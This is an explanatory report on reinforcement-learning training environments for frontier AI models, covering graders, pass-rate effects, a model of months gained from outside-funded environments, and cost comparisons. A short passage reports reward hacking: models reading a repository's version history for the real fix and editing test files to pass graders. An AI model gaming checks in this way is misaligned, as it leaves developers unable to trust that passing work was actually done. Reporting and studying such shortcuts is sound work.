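# How much outside-built training environments can change which skills frontier AI models acquire first

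## Training environments and who builds them

A training environment is the setting in which an AI model practises during training. It includes the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files, software or data those actions affect. It also includes one or more tasks, each with an instruction and a grader, which is the test, program or judging model that scores an attempt. Developers of language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, first train a model to predict text from very large collections of it. Post-training is all the training after that. A growing part of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely.

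RL on automatically graded tasks became a major stage of training in 2025, according to a review by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. Making the environments has since become an industry, which Barber and Denain described for the research group Epoch AI after interviewing 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. Some funders and founders outside the AI developers now want to build environments for skills that reduce risk, such as defending computer networks or helping with safety research, in the hope that models acquire those skills sooner.

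### How a model learns from a task

At each training step, the model attempts each task in a batch many times, and the grader scores every attempt. An update then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model doesn't need to be shown a worked solution. It picks its words partly at random, so its attempts differ, and it learns from the differences between those that worked and those that didn't.

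*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives a recipe for this. The model answered each question 16 times. Fixed rules checked the final answers in mathematics, and a compiler with test cases checked code. Each attempt's "advantage" was its score minus the average of the 16 scores, all divided by their standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the words of the passing attempts more probable and those of the failures less probable. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +3.87, so each success has a larger effect when successes are rare. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students,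 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Training runs in late 2026 use the same loop at a larger scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes training steps in which a model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts before every update. The tasks are a mix of coding, general, visual and cybersecurity work. Producing the attempts took 43.8% of the compute, updating the weights 43.5% and grading 12.7%. The larger of Xiaomi's two models improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, during the run.

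### A broken repository and a spreadsheet

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a coding environment that is about as small as possible. It contains a Python file with a bug in its addition function and a test that fails because of the bug. The model can take up to 20 actions to edit the file. The reward is 1.0 if all tests pass and 0.0 otherwise.

Larger versions start from GitHub, the site where programmers share their projects (repositories). A programmer who fixes a reported bug leaves behind the report, the fix and often some new tests. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team turns these into a task. The report serves as the instruction, the unrepaired project as the environment, and the tests as the grader. The team accepts a grader only if it fails the broken code and passes the repaired code. The grader must also run the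 code, because some candidate graders only searched the files for the expected text.

The model then works at a terminal, as a programmer would. In the set-up that *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, it works inside a sandbox with no internet connection, issuing a command, seeing the output and issuing another until it submits. *SWE-Master* (2026) scores the submission 1 if every test that used to fail now passes and every test that used to pass still does, and 0 otherwise. A partly correct repair therefore scores the same as no repair.

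A rule this strict can still reward the wrong thing. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, and coding environments give models many ways to do it. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists the shortcuts that models took before the developers blocked them. Models read the project's version history, which may contain the real fix, at rates between 4.6% and 20.5%, and edited the test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of an environment's quality, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

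For office work, Barber and Denain give the example of an Excel clone in which the model must build a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. One clone can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment commonly has only one. In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a training set of such spreadsheet tasks using Microsoft Excel itself. Each task has a starting workbook, an instruction in plain English, a correct final workbook that the model never sees, and a list of the cells to be checked. The model looks up headers, fills in formulas, deletes rows and saves the file. The grader then opens the file in Excel, recalculates it and gives credit only if every listed cell matches the correct workbook. The 5,928 tasks came from posts on a public Excel forum, and AI coding agents produced the correct workbooks.

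Chi and colleagues raised a small model's success rate on a public spreadsheet benchmark from 12.0% to 23.4%. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from better instructions and a set of spreadsheet tools, which took the model to 19.3% before any training. RL on these tasks added the remaining 4.1 points in 60 steps. Anyone measuring what an environment taught a model has to exclude gains from instructions and tools.

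### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

If all 16 attempts at a task pass, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all 16 fail. The update then has nothing to move towards or away from, and the attempts have used up computing time for no learning. For a task that the model passes with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one pass and one failure is

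1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶,

a formula that *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives for groups of any size. At a pass rate of 50% practically every group is mixed. At 2% about 28% of groups are, and at one in a thousand fewer than 2%. Smaller groups narrow the useful range, though not by much: *DRIFT* (2026) puts the share of mixed groups at 83.2% or more for pass rates between 20% and 80%, which is the figure for groups of eight.

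*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect in an experiment that trained only on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either in all of 512 attempts or in none. These problems produced no reward signal, so the only remaining influence on the weights was a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In ordinary training runs, *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's test performance relative to a model trained by another method. This correlation is consistent with the experiment, but it can't show how much of the lower performance the failed problems caused.

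Developers use pass rates to choose training tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a filter that drops groups of attempts from each batch if they all pass or all fail. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews methods that get some training signal from groups of attempts that all receive the same score, for instance by using how uncertain the model was at each word. A finer grader can also help. In a test described in the forum post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each tried three times to reproduce the same AI safety experiment. Under pass/fail grading, almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but a checklist of 14 requirements showed steady improvement from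 GPT-3.5 onwards. Even the checklist found little difference among the earliest models' attempts, so the task would have looked impossible to train on in 2023, although the checklist could have been written then.

An environment is therefore useful only from the time a model begins to succeed occasionally until it succeeds nearly every time. Outside builders have to guess when that period will fall for models that are not yet public.

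### Why checkable skills came first

The loop needs many accurate scores. In another passage that Willison quoted, Karpathy said the environment must be resettable, allow many attempts, and reward each attempt automatically. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, makes the more general claim that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei considers a task verifiable if people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the score closely tracks real quality and can rank one answer above another. A finished sudoku meets nearly all of these criteria, while dietary advice does badly because checking it could take years.

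DeepSeek limited its RL on tasks that were hard or slow to grade. Its engineers wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that dependable graders are hard to build for tasks such as writing. For general requests they used a judging model instead, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their second stage of RL, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Software engineering tasks could be graded, but only slowly, so they did little RL there, and the finished model solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repository bugs. Thirteen months later, Chen and colleagues reported 75.3% for a Qwen model trained on their repository tasks. The two models differ in many other ways, so the environments can't account for the whole gap.

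As a result, a model's capability profile is uneven, meaning that at a given time it is better at some skills than others. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimated the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete half the time. It was around 20 times longer for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than for the broader test suite of METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. He had expected a factor of about four. In his experience, taste and judgement were improving much more slowly. He gives two reasons for the gap, and only one concerns training. The other is that a model that can check its own work can keep correcting it during the task. A new training environment wouldn't give it that advantage on a task with no easy check.

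A skill can also improve without practice on its own tasks. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) reports that models trained on questions with almost no programming gained as much on a coding test as models trained on chat requests, about 24 to 26 percentage points. But the quality of open-ended answers depended on how the model was trained.

Still, if the supply of gradable tasks helped determine which skills models acquired first, supplying new tasks might bring other skills forward. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, makes this case for safety research, cyber defence, pandemic preparedness and fact-checking. It warns against presenting general ability as safety. It argues that practice in Python makes a model better at everything, while practice with TransformerLens, a tool for examining the inside of language models, removes an obstacle specific to safety research.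 The argument is strongest when a grader is what's missing and someone knows how to write one. Funding environments helps much less when models can't yet produce an attempt worth grading, or when experts disagree about what a good answer looks like.

### Who builds environments, and for what

AI developers build many of their training environments themselves. The Chinese model *GLM-5* (2026), for example, was trained to repair software, work at a terminal and make slides in environments that its developer built. Developers also buy environments from commercial suppliers, including specialised startups and older data companies such as Mercor and Surge. Copying existing websites takes a lot of rote programming, according to SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science*, so developers have handed much of it to contractors. Firms such as Salesforce or Slack are also natural partners because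 they know their own products best.

Funders and volunteers are a third source. The company Prime Intellect runs an open hub for environments and pays bounties for new ones, and a philanthropic project would also belong here. The fourth source is AI systems, which can now write environments with little human work. These categories overlap. For example, an AI agent inside Alibaba built the 807,693 environments of *SWE-Universe*, and Xiaomi has released some of its own environments for anyone to use.

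A developer can use an environment for RL, supervised fine-tuning or benchmarking, whoever built it. RL is the main use; an employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for it outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded attempts that succeeded. Fine-tuning needs only one good attempt per task, while RL needs a mixture of good and bad ones, and one founder said that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer fine-tuning. Benchmarking measures the model without changing it. The same task can be used for training or benchmarking, but a model's score on a test is unreliable once it has trained on that test, which is why Chen and colleagues removed anything that overlapped with known benchmarks. Suppliers often can't tell which of these purposes their customers use the environments for.

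An outside funder who pays for a network-defence environment, for example, adds to a supply that all of these builders are already expanding. Without the funder, a developer might have made something similar within months, bought it, or had a model write it. The developer might also not use the funder's version. What does the funding change that would not have changed anyway?

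## What has to be estimated: months gained on one skill

The effect of an outside-built environment can be expressed as the number of months earlier a skill reaches a useful level because the environment exists. The reading guide *Superintelligence 29* says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom took a similar view of discoveries in *Superintelligence* (2014), treating a discovery as something that moves the arrival of information earlier. An earlier answer is worth little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, which people or machines will be better equipped to answer later, but it could be worth a lot for AI safety. The essay *Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's conjecture that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. Even if that is true, trying to change the order in which capabilities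 arrive can still make sense.

### Forethought's case for acceleration

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied this idea to AI in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. The paper argues that some AI applications would help people manage existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe. Its examples include forecasting and fact-checking tools, tools for negotiating and verifying agreements, automated AI safety research, information security, and monitoring for new pathogens.

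Forethought concedes that companies will build most valuable applications soon after they become possible, so nobody should expect to bring one forward by decades. But money and people are still flowing into AI because many opportunities remain untaken, which leaves some room to speed up almost any application. Forethought suggests that the most profitable or fashionable ones may be sped up by only weeks or months. Applications that earn little, are hard to envision or face some other obstacle could be sped up by many months or even years. These ranges are Forethought's judgement and don't come from measured cases.

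In a podcast about the paper, Vaintrob explained some of its reasoning. She thinks AI models often have an ability months before anyone turns it into a usable product. She expects the gap to be largest for public goods and for users who spend little on technology, such as government officials. Cyber defence is a harder case. Her interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that AI companies would underspend on their own security, and noted that the community worried about existential risk is much smaller than the security industry. Vaintrob didn't know what the situation was inside AI companies, but thought governments were clearly investing too little.

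Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt list collecting data for a task and designing a way to score it among the ways to speed up an application. They give two reasons why a good scoring method speeds up a skill. It allows fast automated learning, as when the Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, and it gives developers a target to compete on. A training environment supplies both the task and the score. They consider learning algorithms too general to favour one application over another. They also point out that anyone can start speeding up a helpful application, while delaying a harmful one may require broad agreement.

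They argue that a small speed-up could matter because, when AI is improving quickly, a few months can separate systems with very different abilities. A small speed-up might then be enough for a risk-reducing skill to arrive before the risk-raising skill it counters.

### What could cancel a head start

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) discuss why the effect might be small. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If they haven't, a funder's investment may lead them to put their own money elsewhere, so the application soon returns to the path it would have followed anyway. Later, automation may make the funder's work very easy to reproduce. The work may also become obsolete because newer AI systems can't use it or don't need it, as happened to earlier generations of translation software when deep learning arrived. Vaintrob compares such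 work to digging a hole when a big excavator is coming. The hole might be ready a little sooner, but it may be better to build the next excavator.

Most of Forethought's replies are advice about where to invest. Funders can choose applications that companies have little reason to build, or work that will be slow to automate, such as anything that needs human input or biological experiments. They can attract companies to an application by showing that it is valuable. To avoid obsolescence, they can aim for near-term results and prefer good datasets to software designed around one model. The market might also be slow to respond, perhaps taking a year or two.

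That last reply looks weak for training environments in late 2026, when developers can get them from an industry of suppliers or have AI agents build them in bulk. The advice to choose neglected skills is more convincing. A commenter on *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a forum post that opposes this kind of work, similarly thinks that outsiders could improve models' philosophical reasoning. On automating AI research, the commenter thinks outsiders would probably find it very difficult to add anything because AI companies push so hard on it.

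Forethought also argues that a temporary lead can be worth having if it comes at a crucial time or compounds. Vaintrob's example is a boost that lasts only from one generation of GPT models to the next. The new generation might wipe out the advantage, but people would have had better tools in the meantime. Better forecasting tools might also produce useful data sooner, and so bring forward the systems that replace them.

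### Calculating the months gained

A simple calculation, which is not Forethought's, can show how these considerations combine. It covers one skill, measured in points, for instance on a benchmark.

- The skill is **x** points short of a useful level.
- It improves by **r** points a month through everything else that the developer does.
- Training on the outside environment adds **g** points now.
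- If the outside environment didn't exist, a substitute would add the same g points after **s** months. A substitute is any other environment that would teach the same skill, whether it came from the developer's staff, a supplier or an AI system.

Assume also that a model that has trained on the outside environment learns nothing more from the substitute.

With the outside environment, x − g points remain, and the skill arrives after (x − g)/r months, or immediately if g is larger than x. Without the outside environment, ordinary progress alone would take x/r months. If the substitute arrives before then, in month s, and its g points cover the remaining distance, the skill arrives that same month. If some distance still remains, the skill arrives after (x − g)/r months, the same as with the outside environment.

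The months gained are the arrival time without the outside environment minus the arrival time with it. When g is no larger than x, this gives:

- g/r, if s is at least x/r;
- s − (x − g)/r, if s is between (x − g)/r and x/r;
- 0, if s is (x − g)/r or less.

The gain is at most the smaller of g/r and s. The first limit, g/r, is how long ordinary progress would take to add the same g points. The second applies because the outside environment is ahead of its substitute for only s months. The gain is zero if the skill would reach the useful level only after month s even with the outside environment, because by then both versions of the model have had the same training.

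Suppose the skill is 10 points short and improves by 2 points a month, and the environment adds 6 points. With the environment it arrives in month 2. The gain then depends on the substitute:

| Substitute arrives after | Skill arrives without the outside environment | Skill arrives with it | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | month 5 | month 2 | 3 |
| 4 months | month 4 | month 2 | 2 |
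| 1 month | month 2 | month 2 | 0 |

In the last row, the substitute raises the skill to 8 points after one month. The model that trained on the outside environment is also at 8 points by then, and both need another month to reach 10.

The gain also depends on the size of the shortfall. If the skill were 30 points short, it would arrive in month 12 even with the outside environment, so a substitute due that month would leave no gain. With a shortfall of 10 points, the same substitute leaves a gain of three months. An environment for a skill with a large shortfall therefore helps only if no substitute is likely for a long time.

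All of this assumes uptake, meaning that a frontier developer trains on the environment at meaningful scale. If the chance of uptake is **u**, the expected gain is u times the months gained. With a 25% chance of uptake, a gain of three months becomes an expected gain of 0.75 months, or about three weeks.

Choosing a neglected skill may lengthen s but reduce u, since a developer with no plans to build an environment for it may not want one from outside either. When the commenter on *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* proposes a dataset for philosophy, AI researchers often reply that it is too far from the tasks models do in deployment to help much.

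Time spent building the environment and finding a developer to use it also reduces the gain. If training on the environment starts three months from now, the gain falls from three months to two in the table's first row, and from two months to one in the second.

Nobody knows s in advance, and putting its average into the formula can give the wrong answer. If the three values in the table are equally likely, their average is about 5.7 months, for which the formula gives the full gain of three months. But the average of the three gains is only about 1.7 months. It is safer to calculate the gain for several possible dates and then average the results.

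### Where the assumptions can fail

There is some evidence that progress is steady, meaning that r is constant. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose linearly by 14 points a year after September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. But the rate has changed before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024, around the time reasoning models emerged and developers began to focus more on RL. An index of many benchmarks can also rise steadily while a particular skill stalls or jumps.

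If r doubled from 2 to 4 points a month in the example, the largest possible gain would fall from 3 months to 1.5. Vaintrob argues that getting an improvement a month earlier matters more when progress is fast, because models change more in a month. That is true, but an environment that adds a fixed number of points gains fewer months when progress is fast. The two effects cancel out here, because 3 months at 2 points a month and 1.5 months at 4 points a month both come to 6 points.

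Whether r is constant also depends on the scale. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, has grown roughly exponentially. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* therefore uses the logarithm of the time horizon, which rises in an approximately straight line. The environment's contribution has to be measured on the same scale. On a logarithmic scale, going from two hours to three is about eight times as large a step as going from 20 hours to 21.

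Users get new skills only when developers release models. Suppose a developer releases one model in month 4 and the next in month 8. If the substitute is 12 months away, the outside environment gets the skill into the first release instead of the second, and users gain four months instead of three. If the substitute arrives in month 4, just in time for the first release, users gain nothing.

**Equal gains.** The substitute may be worse than the outside environment. If it added only 3 points after one month, the skill would arrive in month 3.5 without the outside environment, so the gain would be 1.5 months instead of zero. If the substitute is better, the outside environment can delay the skill, but only by displacing that substitute. Suppose the developer's staff would have built one worth 8 points after a month, enough to reach the useful level that day. If they cancel it because an outside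 version is available, the skill arrives in month 2 instead of month 1.

**Additive gains.** The calculation treats g as a fixed number of points, whatever else the model has learned. But the tasks may become too easy, so the same environment could add 6 points for one model and none for its successor. A model may also learn part of what the environment teaches through general progress, which would make the real gain smaller.

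This assumption could also fail in ways that increase the gain. Two environments for the same skill might contain different tasks, and a model might learn from both. If their gains added up fully in the table's last row, the skill would arrive after one month instead of two. If an early improvement compounds, as Forethought hopes, r rises and the lead can outlast the substitute's arrival. Anyone relying on this would need to explain how the improvement compounds, for instance which data the improved model would produce and who would train on it.

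An environment can have an effect even when the gain is zero months. In the last row, the model is 6 points better for a month before the substitute catches up. That could matter if the skill is already useful below the chosen level, or if the month falls during an emergency. The calculation measures only when the skill reaches the chosen level, so the choice of level needs a reason.

### When the order changes

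In the table's first row, the environment moves the skill's arrival from month 5 to month 2. Suppose the skill is repairing software flaws, which counters the skill of exploiting them. If AI becomes good at exploiting flaws in month 3 or 4, the environment reverses the order, so that repairing comes first. The environment doesn't change the order if AI becomes good at exploiting flaws in month 1, before repairing arrives in either case, or in month 8, after it arrives in both.

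The environment changes the order only if it brings the risk-reducing skill forward by more months than that skill would otherwise have lagged behind the risk-raising one. If practice in the environment also brings the risk-raising skill forward, those months have to be subtracted from the gain.

A gain of three months can't close a gap of six, which qualifies Forethought's point about small speed-ups. Usually nobody knows the gap, so it's better to treat the gain as a chance of changing the order. If the exploiting skill is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 24 months, a three-month gain has a 3 in 24, or 12.5%, chance of reversing the order. With a 25% chance of uptake, this falls to about 3%. A one-month gain would have a third of that chance. A 3% chance could still justify the money if the right order would prevent enough harm.

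Even if the repairing skill arrives first, it may arrive too late to help. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that a skill has to come early enough for people to build the systems that depend on it. If defenders need two months to put the repairing skill to use, they will be ready in month 4 with the environment and in month 7 without it. The environment then makes the difference only if the exploiting skill arrives between those dates. If it arrives in month 3, the defenders will not be ready even with the environment.

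Some helpful skills have a more general deadline. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* calls the ability to do AI research and development the most worrying capability, because progress would probably become extremely fast once AI could fully automate that work. It says AI should ideally become extremely good at forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements before more dangerous systems exist. An outside funder can try to help AI acquire those skills sooner, but the deadline depends largely on the AI companies, which are trying to automate their own research.

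The order in which the skills arrive is also separate from how soon they arrive. *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* explains that a later arrival can give existing work on reducing risk more time. An environment that brought both skills forward by three months would leave their order unchanged but leave three months less for that work, which is one reason some people worry about speeding up AI in general.

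## Comparing an outside budget with developers' spending

If a developer already spends heavily on a skill, it will probably soon have a substitute for any outside environment that teaches that skill, so the outside environment would lead models to acquire the skill only a few months sooner, if at all. A funder therefore needs to know how its budget compares with developers' spending. Public figures allow only a rough comparison because developers rarely publish what they spend on environments, and suppliers' revenues include payments for many other kinds of training data.

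### Reported plans and actual payments

The best-known figure comes from a September 2025 report in The Information, a technology news outlet, cited by Barber and Denain. It said Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. That year has ended, and there is no public account of what Anthropic spent. The company filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, but coverage of its accounts gives totals for computing and research and no figure for environments.

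Suppliers' revenues are better evidence of what developers pay. Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, researchers and other specialists to judge models' answers and write training tasks. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that The Information obtained a financial document showing that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026. That was 70% more than a year earlier and more than its revenue for all of 2025. About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from companies that develop foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. June's revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year.

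Only part of this money paid for environments, and no published figure gives the share. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the specialists, many of whom assess answers without using an environment. It also used to buy environments from suppliers, including Deeptune, a startup that had recreated hundreds of business applications in two years. Mercor bought Deeptune in July 2026 for an undisclosed sum, according to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026). Mercor's specialists write the tasks and graders, while Deeptune builds the software in which models attempt the tasks. A developer might record both as spending on environments, or count the specialists' work as training data.

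The figures for China have the same problem. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Two entrepreneurs gave Forbes that number and said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for environments. Some of the money probably buys environments, since the newsletter ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba. Divided equally, $500 million would be about $83 million a year for each developer.

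### Whether $1 billion is believable

Investors' estimates of Anthropic's spending on environments are far below $1 billion. The size of ordinary contracts also gives some reason to doubt the $1 billion figure. Barber and Denain's interviewees described contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter, and a researcher at one of the newer AI developers had seen amounts of $300,000 to $500,000. To spend $1 billion in a year, Anthropic would need 250 contracts running all year at $1 million a quarter, or 50 at $5 million a quarter.

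Mercor's revenue also suggests that spending a billion dollars a year on environments alone would make Anthropic a very large buyer in this market. In the first half of 2026, all model developers together paid Mercor at a rate of about $1.1 billion a year for all its work. Such a budget is still possible, because several other large suppliers also sell to developers.

On the other hand, Anthropic could easily afford it. R&D World puts the company's research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion would be about 5% of a year's spending. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, using rough estimates of AI companies' total spending, thought they could reasonably put 5% of it into environments, which he said could easily come to $1 billion.

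The two figures may also measure different things. Anthropic may have discussed a budget and then spent less. Its figure might include salaries for its own environment builders, which don't count as a supplier's revenue, or payments to specialists that an investor would classify as data. Public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, so it makes sense to consider both a $1 billion budget and a smaller one. A $10 million project would equal 1% of a $1 billion budget and 5% of a $200 million one.

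### Spending on research compute

Even $1 billion is small next to what developers spend on computing. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone. At that rate, Anthropic spends $10 million in a little over two hours.

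These totals include computing for Anthropic's customers, so they overstate what is available for research and training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. For OpenAI, Barber and Denain cite a projection of around $19 billion for research compute in 2026, roughly double the year before. That is nearly 40% of the $50 billion that Epoch AI expects OpenAI to spend on all compute this year.

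A project costing $10 million would be about 0.05% of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be why a large developer hasn't built a particular environment. The project's effect on a skill could still be larger than its share of spending, because the compute budget also covers training on ordinary text, experiments and every other skill, and more compute can't replace a missing task.

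### What $10 million buys

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed that a task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. One founder had seen prices in that range and thought $20,000 was possible but rare. Tasks at that price are especially complex software engineering tasks. Barber and Denain also cite a SemiAnalysis figure of around $20,000 for a copy of a website. A good copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000.

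| Item | Price of one | Number that $10 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 | 5,000 to 50,000 |
| Especially complex software task | $20,000 | 500 |
| Website copy | $20,000 | 500 |
| Copy of a complex product | $300,000 | 33 |

A copy of a website or product is of no use for RL without tasks, so a funder may have to buy both. Suppose a funder pays $300,000 for a copy of the software that security teams use, and $1,000 each for 300 tasks inside it. That package costs $600,000, so $10 million would buy 16 of them, with 4,800 tasks in total. If the same software could support 1,000 tasks, a package would cost $1.3 million, and $10 million would buy seven, with 7,000 tasks. Adding tasks to existing software is cheaper than starting again, but the tasks are less varied. This trade-off matters less for code repairs, because setting up another software project is relatively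 cheap.

The price also depends on who else may use the work. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost about four or five times as much as a sale that leaves the supplier free to sell to others. A funder who wants every developer to train on an environment doesn't need exclusive rights. But if the funder wants to publish the environment for free, the supplier can't expect to sell it again and may ask for a price closer to the exclusive one. If the typical prices are for non-exclusive sales and the supplier charges the full premium, $10 million would buy only 1,000 to 12,500 tasks. A funder could avoid the premium by hiring its own builders, or by letting the supplier keep selling the work to developers at a low agreed price.

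Even 1,000 tasks would be more than a trivial number. According to EconoTimes, Mercor said in a September 2026 guide that its specialists had prepared 1,928 tasks to further train one of Alibaba's larger Qwen models. At typical prices, that many tasks would cost about $390,000 to $3.9 million. Mercor reported that the model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor sells this kind of work and chose which result to publish, so a funder shouldn't expect the same gain elsewhere. Still, the example suggests that $10 million is enough for a serious attempt to improve one skill.

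A $10 million budget would also make the funder a sizeable customer. It is nearly a quarter of the $43 million that Deeptune, a specialised startup, raised from investors in March 2026. It would pay for 25 quarterly contracts at $400,000 each.

### The compute needed to train on the tasks

The price of a task doesn't include the cost of training on it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, of about $2,400 of compute per task. At that rate, training on 5,000 tasks would cost a developer $12 million in compute, and training on 50,000 would cost $120 million. The developer would spend more than the funder in either case.

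Greenblatt's estimate is much lower, at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software engineering task. Both estimates multiply the number of attempts by the cost of each attempt. Mechanize assumes that a task appears five times in training and that the model makes 64 attempts each time, or 320 in total. Each attempt uses 500,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes) at $15 per million, so it costs $7.50. Greenblatt assumes 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each.

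The estimates differ because an attempt costs between 7.5 and 75 times as much in Mechanize's calculation as in Greenblatt's. The number of attempts doesn't explain the difference, since 320 is well within Greenblatt's range. At 320 attempts, his costs would give $32 to $320 per task. Mechanize's cost per attempt would fall to $1 if an attempt used only about 67,000 tokens at the same price, or if it used all 500,000 at $2 per million tokens instead of $15.

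Mechanize's assumption about length seems reasonable for hard tasks. A reader who questioned Greenblatt's estimate noted that attempts at hard software tasks often use millions of tokens, and models now work on tasks for longer than they did in 2025, when both estimates appeared. Mechanize's price of $15 per million tokens is easier to doubt. A developer running its own model doesn't pay another company's profit margin, so its cost could be well below that.

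DeepSeek and Xiaomi used groups of 16 attempts instead of 64, which would reduce Mechanize's estimate to $600 per task if nothing else changed. But producing the attempts took less than half of the compute in Xiaomi's run, and grading them and updating the model took the rest. If the price per token covers only the attempts, the full cost of training would be more than twice the estimate.

For a $10 million project, the estimates give a very wide range:

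| Compute per task | 5,000 tasks at $2,000 each | 50,000 tasks at $200 each |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (Greenblatt, low) | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| $1,000 (Greenblatt, high) | $5 million | $50 million |
| $2,400 (Mechanize) | $12 million | $120 million |

The low figures probably apply to short tasks that need few steps, and the high ones to long software tasks. Even $120 million is about 0.6% of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026. A large developer could afford that if it wanted the skill, though a smaller one might not be able to.

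The calculation also limits how a developer could have spent $1 billion on environments. That budget would buy five million tasks at $200 each, and training on all of them at Mechanize's rate would take $12 billion of compute, about three times Anthropic's research compute for all of 2025. If the tasks cost $2,000 each, the compute would cost $1.2 billion. A $1 billion budget is therefore more plausible if the tasks were expensive, if training on each one cost much less than Mechanize estimates, or if Anthropic never used many of them for training.

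Mechanize uses its estimate to argue that developers should pay for better tasks, because a cheap, badly made task can waste compute worth more than the money it saved. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Greenblatt broadly agrees, and thinks it could be reasonable to spend a similar order of magnitude on a task and on the compute for training on it. But he expects the typical environment to cost much less than Mechanize's argument implies, perhaps a tenth as much or less. The argument matters to a funder because the developer pays for the compute. If a funder spent $10 million on 50,000 poor tasks instead of 5,000 good ones, training on them could cost the developer far more and teach the model less.

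### A small share of the total, perhaps a large share of one skill

A $10 million project looks negligible next to total spending on environments. It would equal 1% of a $1 billion budget. If that budget grew by 70% a year, as Mercor's revenue did, the project would equal only about 0.6% of it a year later. A funder can't expect to change how much a frontier model learns from environments overall.

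But the money doesn't have to be spread over everything a model learns. Barber and Denain found that coding and office work were the main areas of demand, and one founder said that developers concentrate on what is valuable and easy to quantify. A skill with few paying users may receive very little. No public figures divide a developer's environment spending by skill, so the amounts in this table are only illustrations:

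| Developer's yearly spending on the skill | Increase from an extra $10 million |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 2% |
| $50 million | 20% |
| $5 million | 200% |
| $500,000 | 2,000% |

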